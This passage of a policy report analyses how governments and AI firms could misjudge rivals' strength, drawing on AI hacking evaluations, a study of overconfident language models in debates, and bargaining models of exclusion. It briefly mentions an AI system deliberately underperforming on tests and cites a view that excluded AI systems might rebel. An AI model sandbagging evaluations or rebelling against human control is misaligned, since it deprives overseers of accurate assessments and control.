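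Anyone can test a released model. This is easiest with an open-weight model, which its developer lets people download and run themselves. Epoch AI had the open-weight model GLM-5.3 study security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users. The model worked out how to attack six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

Algorithms and unreleased models are much harder to see. A count of chips does not show how well a developer uses them, and a developer may have a far better model than any it sells. In August 2026 the AI company OpenAI said it was delaying the release of a model named Astra because the model had reached a critical level of hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The public learned this from OpenAI, which said it wanted to be open with the public and with security experts about a possible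 shift in capabilities. But a government planning to use such a model in a war would have had good reason to keep it secret.

### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network that it named Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, explains that AISI's earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find, but this one did not. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for three OpenAI models:

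| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

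In August, OpenAI was still introducing a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for cyber defenders. A rival that judged OpenAI by that model would have concluded that the company could not break into a network like Zero Energy. By mid-November, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, that conclusion was wrong. A party that seems weak enough to exclude from a settlement may therefore not stay weak for long.

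The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The measured improvement between models also depends on the test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy tasks and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any of the most difficult tasks. Two governments that relied on different tests could reach different estimates even if neither had secret information.

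Forecasts of progress have also gone out of date. AISI measures a model's hacking ability by how long human experts would need for the tasks it can complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this time was doubling every 8 months, which implies 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which implies 5.9-fold growth, and newer models then exceeded that trend too.

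Rapid progress can cause disagreement because developers learn about their own models first. If ability doubles every T months and a rival's information is L months old, the rival's figure is too low by a factor of

2^(L/T).

If a rival's information is four months old, the developer's current ability is 1.4 times what the rival sees if ability doubles every 8 months, and 1.8 times if it doubles every 4.7 months. A careful rival would allow for this and assume that unreleased models are better than released ones. But it could not allow for a jump that broke the trend, because only the developer would know about it.

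### Gaps that outsiders can measure

Outsiders can still estimate some differences in ability fairly well. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combines several hacking tests into one score for Epoch AI. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. AISI has measured the same gap. Two other estimates, by Epoch AI and by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, cover general ability:

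| Estimate | Ability | How far the best open-weight models were behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |

These figures are close enough to suggest that two well-informed governments would not disagree much about released models. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about its own model once there is enough evidence. Ho's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* collects the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and puts the model's hacking ability about seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

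But estimates like these leave out models that developers have not revealed. AISI also warns that its own figure does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps. Nor does a gap in months measure either side's chance of winning. Only a few months separated a model that never broke into Zero Energy from one that always did, so governments could agree that one side was six months behind and still disagree about what that would mean in a war.

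### Whether opposing models both expect to win

States and firms may also rely on AI systems to judge their chances, and those systems may be overconfident. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested this by having ten language models debate six policy questions in pairs. In each debate, both models gave three speeches and stated their chance of winning after each one. Only one side can win a debate, so the estimates should average 50% however good each model is.

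In the main experiment, each model faced a different one. In three others, it faced a copy of itself:

| Opponent | Average estimate after the first speech | Average estimate after the last speech | Debates in which both ended above 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A different model | 73% | 83% | 62% |
| A copy, described as equally capable | 64% | 75% | 35% |
| A copy, with estimates visible to both | 64% | 74% | 33% |
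| A copy, with the chance of winning given as exactly 50% | 50% | 57% | none |

In debates between different models, the two estimates added up to 1.46 on average after the first speech and 1.67 after the last. If these had been estimates about a war, a deal would have been possible at the end only if the combined costs of fighting were more than 67% of the value of the prize.

Private information explains little of this. Each model could read nearly everything its opponent had said, yet its confidence grew as the debate went on. Showing the models each other's estimates made almost no difference, although rational agents with a common prior should have moved towards agreement. Some of the estimates they saw may have been bluffs. The pattern looks more like the unfounded optimism that Blainey described than like a disagreement between careful governments that have different private information.

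A debate is a poor substitute for a war, partly because a model in a debate cannot count troops or test a weapon. The models tested, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also date from early 2025 or before and are far weaker than those of late 2026. Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that larger or more capable models were less overconfident, but ten models from one period are weak evidence about later ones. Humans are overconfident too. In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average.

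Telling the models that the odds were exactly even removed their initial overconfidence, but their estimates still rose by 7 points during the debate, compared with 11 when they knew only that their opponent was equally capable. An outside estimate that both sides trusted might therefore help, though in a real dispute nobody could supply the true odds.

### AI advice on whether to fight

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, expect governments to make increasing use of AI in deciding whether to go to war, though they admit that this is still speculative. The clearest recent examples are of AI used in fighting wars. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the American military used AI in its war on Iran to combine intelligence and help choose targets. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or peril?*, argues that such tools could change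 leaders' calculations about violence and make escalation more likely.

A major concern is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's output. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes this danger in systems that are supposed to remove uncertainty in war. Automation bias could make a leader more certain of an estimate than the evidence allows, even if the estimate is accurate. Schub expects this kind of false certainty to make war more likely.

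Governments may also receive conflicting advice. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which often cooperate badly, and Erskine and Miller think each may build its own AI systems. A president who saw the systems disagree might become more cautious, or might just choose the most welcome answer.

Erskine and Miller also hold that language models cannot reason or seek the truth. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's tests, in which the Astra models formed hypotheses and ran experiments to find a way into the network. But their concern about automation bias does not depend on that claim, because a leader has more reason to defer to a system that is usually right, and may then miss its errors.

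AI advice could also make war less likely. Erskine and Miller describe an article by Vold, who thinks AI could help commanders compare their options and offset the effects of emotion and fatigue. Fearon included both emotion and the complexity of war among his three sources of conflicting estimates, and he thought complexity might matter more than military secrets. If two governments gave the same evidence to equally good forecasting systems, complexity should cause less disagreement.

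Governments would have to trust the forecasts, though. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a blog post based on a summer project at the Stanford Existential Risk Institute, suggests that each government might run its own system and stick to that system's conclusions. Sticking to them would be easier if nobody could see how the systems reached their conclusions.

AI could also help governments discover one another's secrets. The post cites a 2021 study in which Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke found that states with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to be involved in disputes with many deaths. But the post's author doubts that better prediction would greatly reduce private information, because states have reason to create new uncertainty, as Meirowitz and Sartori argued. The author expects better prediction to make war less likely between a great power and a small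 one, but to make little difference between two great powers.

### Proof and the incentive to mislead

Outside tests and inspections could help a strong side that has no believable way to show its strength. AISI's tests, for example, gave other governments better evidence about Astra than OpenAI's own word did. Where strength is as easy to prove as it was at Munfordville, a weak side would still want to seem strong, but it could no longer gain much by misrepresenting its strength.

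A strong side that wants to look weak is harder to judge. It can refuse to be tested, or show inspectors only its older models. An AI system might also deliberately do badly on a test. Tests can show that a system has an ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one, and they reveal little about a side's resolve.

Proving strength can also harm the side that does it. Lindsey's attackers would have lost the advantage of surprise. A government that demonstrates a secret way into a rival's network gives the rival a chance to close it. A firm that reveals its algorithm to prove that it is better may lose its lead.

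Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton study a possible solution in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. Their agents can prove facts about themselves, and can choose to disclose those facts only if the other side makes a binding commitment. In one example, a country cannot prove that its army is strong without also revealing a weak point. It would normally keep both facts secret, but it can safely disclose them to an opponent that has bound itself not to exploit the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton give conditions under which agents with these abilities can avoid wasteful outcomes such as war.

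The ultimatum example shows what this could achieve. D wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, S thinks either is equally likely, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Suppose that proving its strength would also reveal a flaw that S could use to cut D's chance of winning to 0.3. S would then offer only 0.2, so a strong D does not prove its strength. S gambles by offering 0.3, which only a weak D would accept, so the risk of war is one half.

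If S can bind itself not to use the flaw, a strong D can prove its strength and accept 0.6. S then knows that a D that gives no proof is weak, and offers it 0.3. There is no war, and S's average payoff rises from 0.45 to 0.55. D gets no more than before, so S would have to offer slightly more than 0.6 to give a strong D a positive reason to disclose.

This removes both D's reason to hide its strength and its inability to prove it, but only because S can make a promise that D can check. Computer programs that could read each other's code might be able to make such promises, though they would also have to prove that the code they showed was the code that would act. States cannot bind themselves in this way. Present AI systems would also struggle to, because developers cannot reliably tell from a system's internal workings what it will do.

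### When openness could provoke an attack

An accurate report about a rival's AI could also start a war, by showing that power is about to shift. In Powell's example, war destroys a fifth of the prize, and B, which is very patient, attacks if it expects A's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points. Suppose A has a secret AI project, and B thinks it is equally likely to raise A's chance by 10 or 35 points. The average is 22.5, so B waits. If A allows an inspection and B learns that the true figure is 35, B attacks.

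Secrecy would be more dangerous if B feared a larger shift. If B thought the rise would be either 10 or 45 points, it would expect an average of 27.5 and, without an inspection, would attack. An inspection would prevent the war half the time, by showing B that the rise was only 10 points. Openness is therefore riskiest when a rival underestimates what is coming, as AISI did when it built Zero Energy.

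Better information can also show a rival what to attack. Erskine and Miller describe how AI might help governments find mobile land-based missiles or submarines, which states rely on to survive a nuclear attack and strike back. A government that could find these weapons might be tempted to destroy them, and one that feared losing its own might use them first. Erskine and Miller think AI is unlikely to make a disarming nuclear strike attractive in the foreseeable future, but they think doubts about whether these weapons would survive could still be dangerous in a crisis.

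Inspectors could reduce this danger by confirming what an AI system can do without revealing its design or where it runs. B would then learn how far power was about to shift without learning where to strike. But if the shift was too large for B to accept, B would still have a reason to attack whatever it could find.

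## Deciding whom to exclude under uncertainty about strength

Even without reliable inspections, a leading government or AI firm has to decide whether to offer an outsider anything. In the ultimatum model, exclusion is the harshest possible offer, in which the leader, S, keeps everything and the outsider, D, either submits or fights. The analysis below takes the model that Slantchev and Tarar use and applies it to this offer. This application was worked out for this report and is not a published result.

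### When exclusion leads to war

D submits if war would be worth nothing to it or less. War is worth ph − cD to a strong D and pw − cD to a weak one, so the result depends on how D's cost of war compares with its two possible chances of winning:

| D's chances and cost | Who fights if S offers nothing | What S should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ph is at or below cD | Nobody | Exclude D |
| ph is above cD, but pw is not | Only a strong D | Exclude D if it is unlikely enough to be strong |
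| pw is above cD | Every D | Offer something |

When even a strong D would submit, S keeps everything, and a mistake about D's type costs S nothing.

If even a weak D would fight when excluded, exclusion always leads to war, and S can do better by offering pw − cD, which a weak D accepts. Suppose D wins with probability 0.3 if it is strong and 0.15 if it is weak, war costs each side 0.1, and S thinks there is a 20% chance that D is strong. S then expects 0.72 from excluding D and 0.88 from offering it 0.05.

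Exclusion is a gamble when only a strong D would fight. S gets the whole good if D is weak and 1 − ph − cS if D is strong, which averages 1 − q(ph + cS). To be sure of peace, S would have to offer ph − cD and keep 1 − ph + cD. S therefore gains by excluding D only when

q < (ph − cD) / (ph + cS).

This is the threshold k with cD in place of pw, because S cannot offer less than nothing. A weak D's exact chance of winning doesn't matter as long as it is too small to make D fight.

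Suppose D wins a war with probability 0.3 if it is strong and 0.05 if it is weak, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. S then does better by excluding D only if q, the probability that D is strong, is below 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. If S believes q is 0.2, it excludes D and expects a payoff of 0.92. If q is really 0.6, the expected payoff from exclusion is only 0.76, less than the 0.80 S could get from a deal.

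This mistake lowers S's average payoff by only 0.04, even though the risk of war is three times what S expected. A strong D loses nothing, since war and the deal are both worth 0.2 to it. A weak D loses the most, because it gets nothing instead of 0.2. A leader that can fight with small losses therefore has little reason of its own to check its estimate.

The same mistake is much more expensive if war would hurt S badly:

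| S's cost of war | S excludes D if it thinks the chance that D is strong is below | Value of exclusion if that chance is really 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 67% | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 33% | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 0.40 |

The deal is worth 0.80 to S in every row. If S's cost is 0.7 and it thinks there is only a 10% chance that D is strong, it excludes D, expecting 0.9, but on average gets less than half of that.

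### Whether overwhelming power makes exclusion safe

One view is that the holders of advanced AI would be so strong that every outsider would submit. Goldstein comes close to this view when he explains why he studies AI systems about as powerful as humans. He writes that strategic models "have no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because conflict becomes less destructive as the gap in power grows.

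However, a low cost of war for S is not enough to make D submit. If cS falls to zero in the example, S becomes bolder and a strong D still fights. When that happens, S loses ph + cS compared with getting everything. At the extreme Goldstein has in mind, both terms are close to zero, so it hardly matters to S if it is wrong about D.

A leader may find it harder to reach that position than its weapons suggest, because when D's independence is at stake, D's cost of war is smaller relative to what is in dispute. In the example, if cD fell from 0.1 to 0.04, even a weak D would fight, with its 5% chance of winning. S could know the odds exactly and still be wrong about who would submit. Debs's examples of war between unequal states show that visible superiority does not guarantee submission.

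The leader's attitude to risk matters too. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, describes a scenario in which the United States and China compete for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly all future resources. The winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets one. Each side values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. Competing at even odds is therefore worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer to take 5,000 each.

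The gain from such a deal shrinks almost to nothing as one side becomes certain to win, and Forethought warns that the losers may then end up with nothing. But on its assumptions the leader has to be very certain indeed. The formula implies that a leader with a 99% chance of winning would give up as many as 880 of the 10,000 units to remove the remaining risk. At 99.9% it would still give up 92. (An outsider that agreed with these odds would settle for little more than one unit, so a leader that could make an ultimatum would need to offer almost nothing.)

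Forethought assumes that the two sides agree on the odds, but its formula also shows how much disagreement a deal could survive. Suppose the leader puts its own chance of winning at 99% and the outsider puts its own at 50%. Although these estimates add up to 149%, both sides would prefer a deal to competing if it gave the outsider between 100 and 880 units. If both sides were risk-neutral, as in the ultimatum model, a deal would be possible only if the combined costs of war exceeded 49% of the prize.

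A leader that valued every extra unit equally would give up only 100 units at 99%, before counting any losses from war. Forethought thinks people with impartial moral goals may come closer to valuing resources this way. A leader with such goals might be more willing to exclude others than a selfish one that already had all it could use.

### How a leader could misjudge an outsider

The opposing view is that a leader who believes every outsider would submit may be mistaken. One reason is that outsiders may be hiding their strength. Forethought warns that the technology needed for a decisive advantage might be easy to build up in secret and hard to monitor.

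An outsider cannot easily correct the leader's mistake by saying how strong it is. In the example, a weak D would gain 0.2 if S believed it was strong, so S should ignore any claim that D does not back up. Even a strong D that could prove its strength would gain nothing from doing so unless S offered more than war is worth to D.

Outsiders may also be able to do serious damage without winning. A November 2026 interview in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter discusses whether the United States could shut its rivals out of space, since SpaceX could give it about 99% of the world's launch capacity once the Starship rocket is flying. The rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites, so a 99% share of launches would not mean a 99% chance of winning. The interview also covers whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Avi Parrack, one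 of the researchers interviewed, expects the United States to develop that capability but not to use it.

The threat of damage should deter S only if D would carry it out. Suppose D could inflict a cost of 0.7 on S but had no chance of gaining anything by fighting. War would be worth −cD to D, so D would do better to submit, and S could ignore the threat. The threat is more believable if the damage might later force S to concede something, since p can also stand for the share D expects to end up with.

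D could also bind itself to retaliate. Forethought considers AI systems programmed to strike back even when retaliating no longer makes sense, as Cold War planners imagined for nuclear weapons. But it notes that the other side might be unable to verify what such a system would do. A leader could then dismiss a real commitment as a bluff and exclude an outsider that was certain to retaliate.

The possibility of damage is thus a weaker objection to the argument from overwhelming power than it first appears. Even if an outsider could damage the leader, the leader could be right that the outsider would give way, unless the outsider had some hope of gain, some indifference to its own losses or a commitment that the leader believed.

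### Several outsiders

A leader usually has to decide about more than one outsider. Suppose S has separate disputes with five outsiders, each with a 20% chance of being strong and the same chances and costs as in the main example. If their strengths are independent, excluding each one is a good gamble for S, but the chance that at least one will fight is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

Their strength might instead depend on the same fact, such as whether a publicly downloadable AI model can break into S's networks. The chance of any war would then be only 20%, but all five would fight at once.

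The gamble gets worse for S if each war does damage in all of S's disputes. With seven outsiders, a war that takes 0.1 of every prize from S takes the equivalent of 0.7 of one prize. The threshold then falls from 50% to 20%, as it did when a single outsider could do that much harm.

Outsiders can also form an alliance. Suppose two of them share a dispute with S, and each has an 8% chance of winning alone and a cost of war of 0.1, so each would submit if alone. If together they have a 30% chance and would divide the prize equally, war is worth 0.15 − 0.1, or 0.05, to each, and they fight. A leader that judged them one at a time would expect no resistance. If their joint chance were 16%, the sum of their separate chances, war would be worth −0.02 to each and both would still submit. An alliance therefore changes the result only if it raises their joint chance above that sum or lowers their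 cost of war.

S could try to split the alliance. If it offers one outsider slightly more than 0.05 to stay out, the other submits, and S keeps almost 0.95 instead of the 0.6 it would expect from war. But once the alliance is gone, S has no reason to keep giving the first outsider its share, because that outsider would not fight alone. The outsider can foresee this, so it should refuse unless S hands over the share in advance or can bind itself to the deal. S also has to know that the alliance exists, so it cannot split a secret one this way.

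*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes an open alliance of this kind. Countries that do not lead in AI, such as France and the United Kingdom, would help establish an international body to control computing power. Each member would also have its own means of monitoring and halting dangerous AI development anywhere in the world. Countries would announce early what would make them act, which could reduce the leader's uncertainty about their resolve. But the proposal would also enable many governments to start a confrontation, so S would have to judge each of them correctly.

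### Groups shut out of government

Civil wars provide evidence about what excluded groups do. For Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010), in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, nearly a hundred experts helped to record which ethnic groups had a share of executive power in each country from 1946 to 2005. The study then counted how often an armed conflict with the government, with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, began in a group's name:

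| Group's position | Years observed, all groups together | Years in which a conflict began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares central power | 8,241 | 0.33% |
| Has regional power only | 5,433 | 0.24% |
| Has no power, without targeted discrimination | 7,482 | 0.60% |
| Faces targeted discrimination | 4,506 | 0.93% |
| Has declared its territory independent | 476 | 3.99% |

Groups outside central government, taken together, rebelled in 0.66% of years. After allowing for differences such as national income, group size and past conflict, Cederman and colleagues estimate that these groups were about three times as likely to rebel as groups that shared power.

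Exclusion therefore caused no new war in the great majority of years, which fits the idea that most excluded groups are too weak to resist. But small annual risks add up, which matters for any settlement meant to be permanent. If the rate stayed at 0.66% a year, an excluded group would have about a 28% chance of rebelling at least once in 50 years, compared with 15% for a group that shared power.

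Larger excluded groups were more likely to rebel, as the model would predict if numbers improve a group's chance of winning. Losing power in the previous two years raised the risk of rebellion about fivefold. Cederman and colleagues attribute this to resentment, which would make a group more willing to endure the harm of fighting. A leader that used advanced AI to take everything would impose such a loss on every state and group that now has some power.

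The low rate among groups with regional power suggests that a modest concession might keep the peace almost as well as a full share of government. The evidence is not strong, because the difference between these groups and powerless ones is no longer statistically significant once the study controls for other factors.

The study records exclusion and rebellion but not what rulers believed, so these figures don't show that governments misjudged the groups they excluded. A ruler who knew the exact risk of rebellion might still have excluded a group.

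Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, uses evidence from sub-Saharan Africa to explain why rulers might exclude rivals despite the risk of civil war. Factions that rule together also share control of the army, and none can credibly promise not to use it to seize power. A ruler who fears a coup therefore removes rivals first and accepts a greater risk of civil war. Rulers were especially likely to exclude the allies who had helped them take power. In the three years after such a purge, those allies and their ethnic groups were sixteen times as likely to rebel as when they had been at the top of the government. The Peace Research Institute Oslo describes the argument of Roessler's later book as a trap, in which including a group lowers the risk of civil war but raises the risk of a coup.

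The exclusion threshold can take account of this. If a deal with D would expose S to a danger worth g, S excludes D when

q < (ph − cD + g) / (ph + cS).

With g at 0.1, the threshold in the main example rises from 50% to 75%. If S correctly put the chance that D was strong at 60%, it would now exclude D, because exclusion is worth 0.76 and a deal only 0.70. A commitment problem would have caused the resulting war, though anyone looking back might conclude that S had underestimated D.

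Wimmer, Cederman and Min (2009) found the same tension across countries. States that excluded large parts of their population faced more rebellions, but violent infighting was more likely where many competing elites shared power. Including everyone is therefore not a sure way to avoid war.

Holders of advanced AI could face Roessler's problem in a severe form, since a partner with access to the technology might use it to take everything. Forethought similarly argues that either side of an agreement between great powers would have a strong reason to break it once confident of winning. Holders could then exclude partners out of distrust even if everyone judged relative strength correctly.

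Historical rates of civil war may overstate what outsiders could do. Ethnic groups fight by recruiting people, and the number of fighters may matter much less against automated weapons and surveillance.

The excluded group might also be AI systems. Goldstein thinks governments may keep them in servitude, which would give them a powerful incentive to rebel. Even without a government of their own, loosely coordinated systems might wage a guerrilla war, especially in a weak state. He suggests reducing the risk by letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions. Roessler's findings are a reason for caution, because a share of power could also give those systems the means to seize the rest.

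### Dividing the long-term future

Recent writing on how to divide the resources of space and the distant future addresses exclusion more directly, though it focuses more on whether exclusion would be right than on whether a leader might misjudge an outsider's strength. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* applies Fearon's reasoning to people with different values. Rivals with perfect information should divide what they are contesting roughly according to each side's odds of winning, so more powerful rivals get more of what they want. By this logic, a group with no chance of winning gets nothing.

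The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises its aim as slowing development enough for the world to be ready. The scenario's epilogue gives everyone a claim on distant resources. One reader objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists. Another replied that the obvious alternative to tolerance was an all-out contest over the future, and that the winner might be no better. Citing past wars over religion, the second reader argued that agreeing to live and let live had worked better than most other deals.

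The reader who raised the objection was worried about a large part of humanity, yet assumed that somebody could refuse these groups a share. The reply does not depend on knowing how strong the groups are, because the danger it identifies is the contest itself. That danger is also why the two sides in the bargaining model have reason to prefer a deal.

*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* reports that *AI 2040* also warns about deciding shares by strength. The fear is that people who expect bargaining power to determine the outcome will spend the crucial years competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. The exclusion model supports this. An outsider with a 10% chance of winning and a cost of fighting of 0.1 gets nothing. If it visibly raised that chance to 30%, S would have to offer it 0.2 to be sure of peace, so the outsider would be willing to spend up to 0.2 on becoming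 more dangerous.

One response is to make agreements before anyone knows who will lead. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that deals made in shared ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit instead of bargaining power. Such a deal would spare a future leader from deciding whom to exclude, but only if it still bound that leader once the leader could take everything. Forethought is more hopeful than not that governments could enforce such deals, but is fairly unsure.

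Exclusion may also have a drawback that the basic model leaves out. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that the most likely way to reach a very good future is for some people to agree on what is good and to trade or compromise with the rest. A leader that excludes others loses the chance to trade with them. If a deal with D would bring S an extra 0.1 through such trade, the threshold in the main example falls from 50% to 25%.

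*Carving up the future* compares a hurried settlement between today's leading powers to the treaty by which Spain and Portugal divided the Americas. Spain and Portugal finished negotiating within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493, with no maps and only the accounts of a single voyage. The treaty gave nothing to the people who lived there or to any other European power. England and France later founded colonies in North America anyway. Knowing their rivals' strength in 1494 would have done little to help Spain and Portugal predict who could challenge the division a century later.
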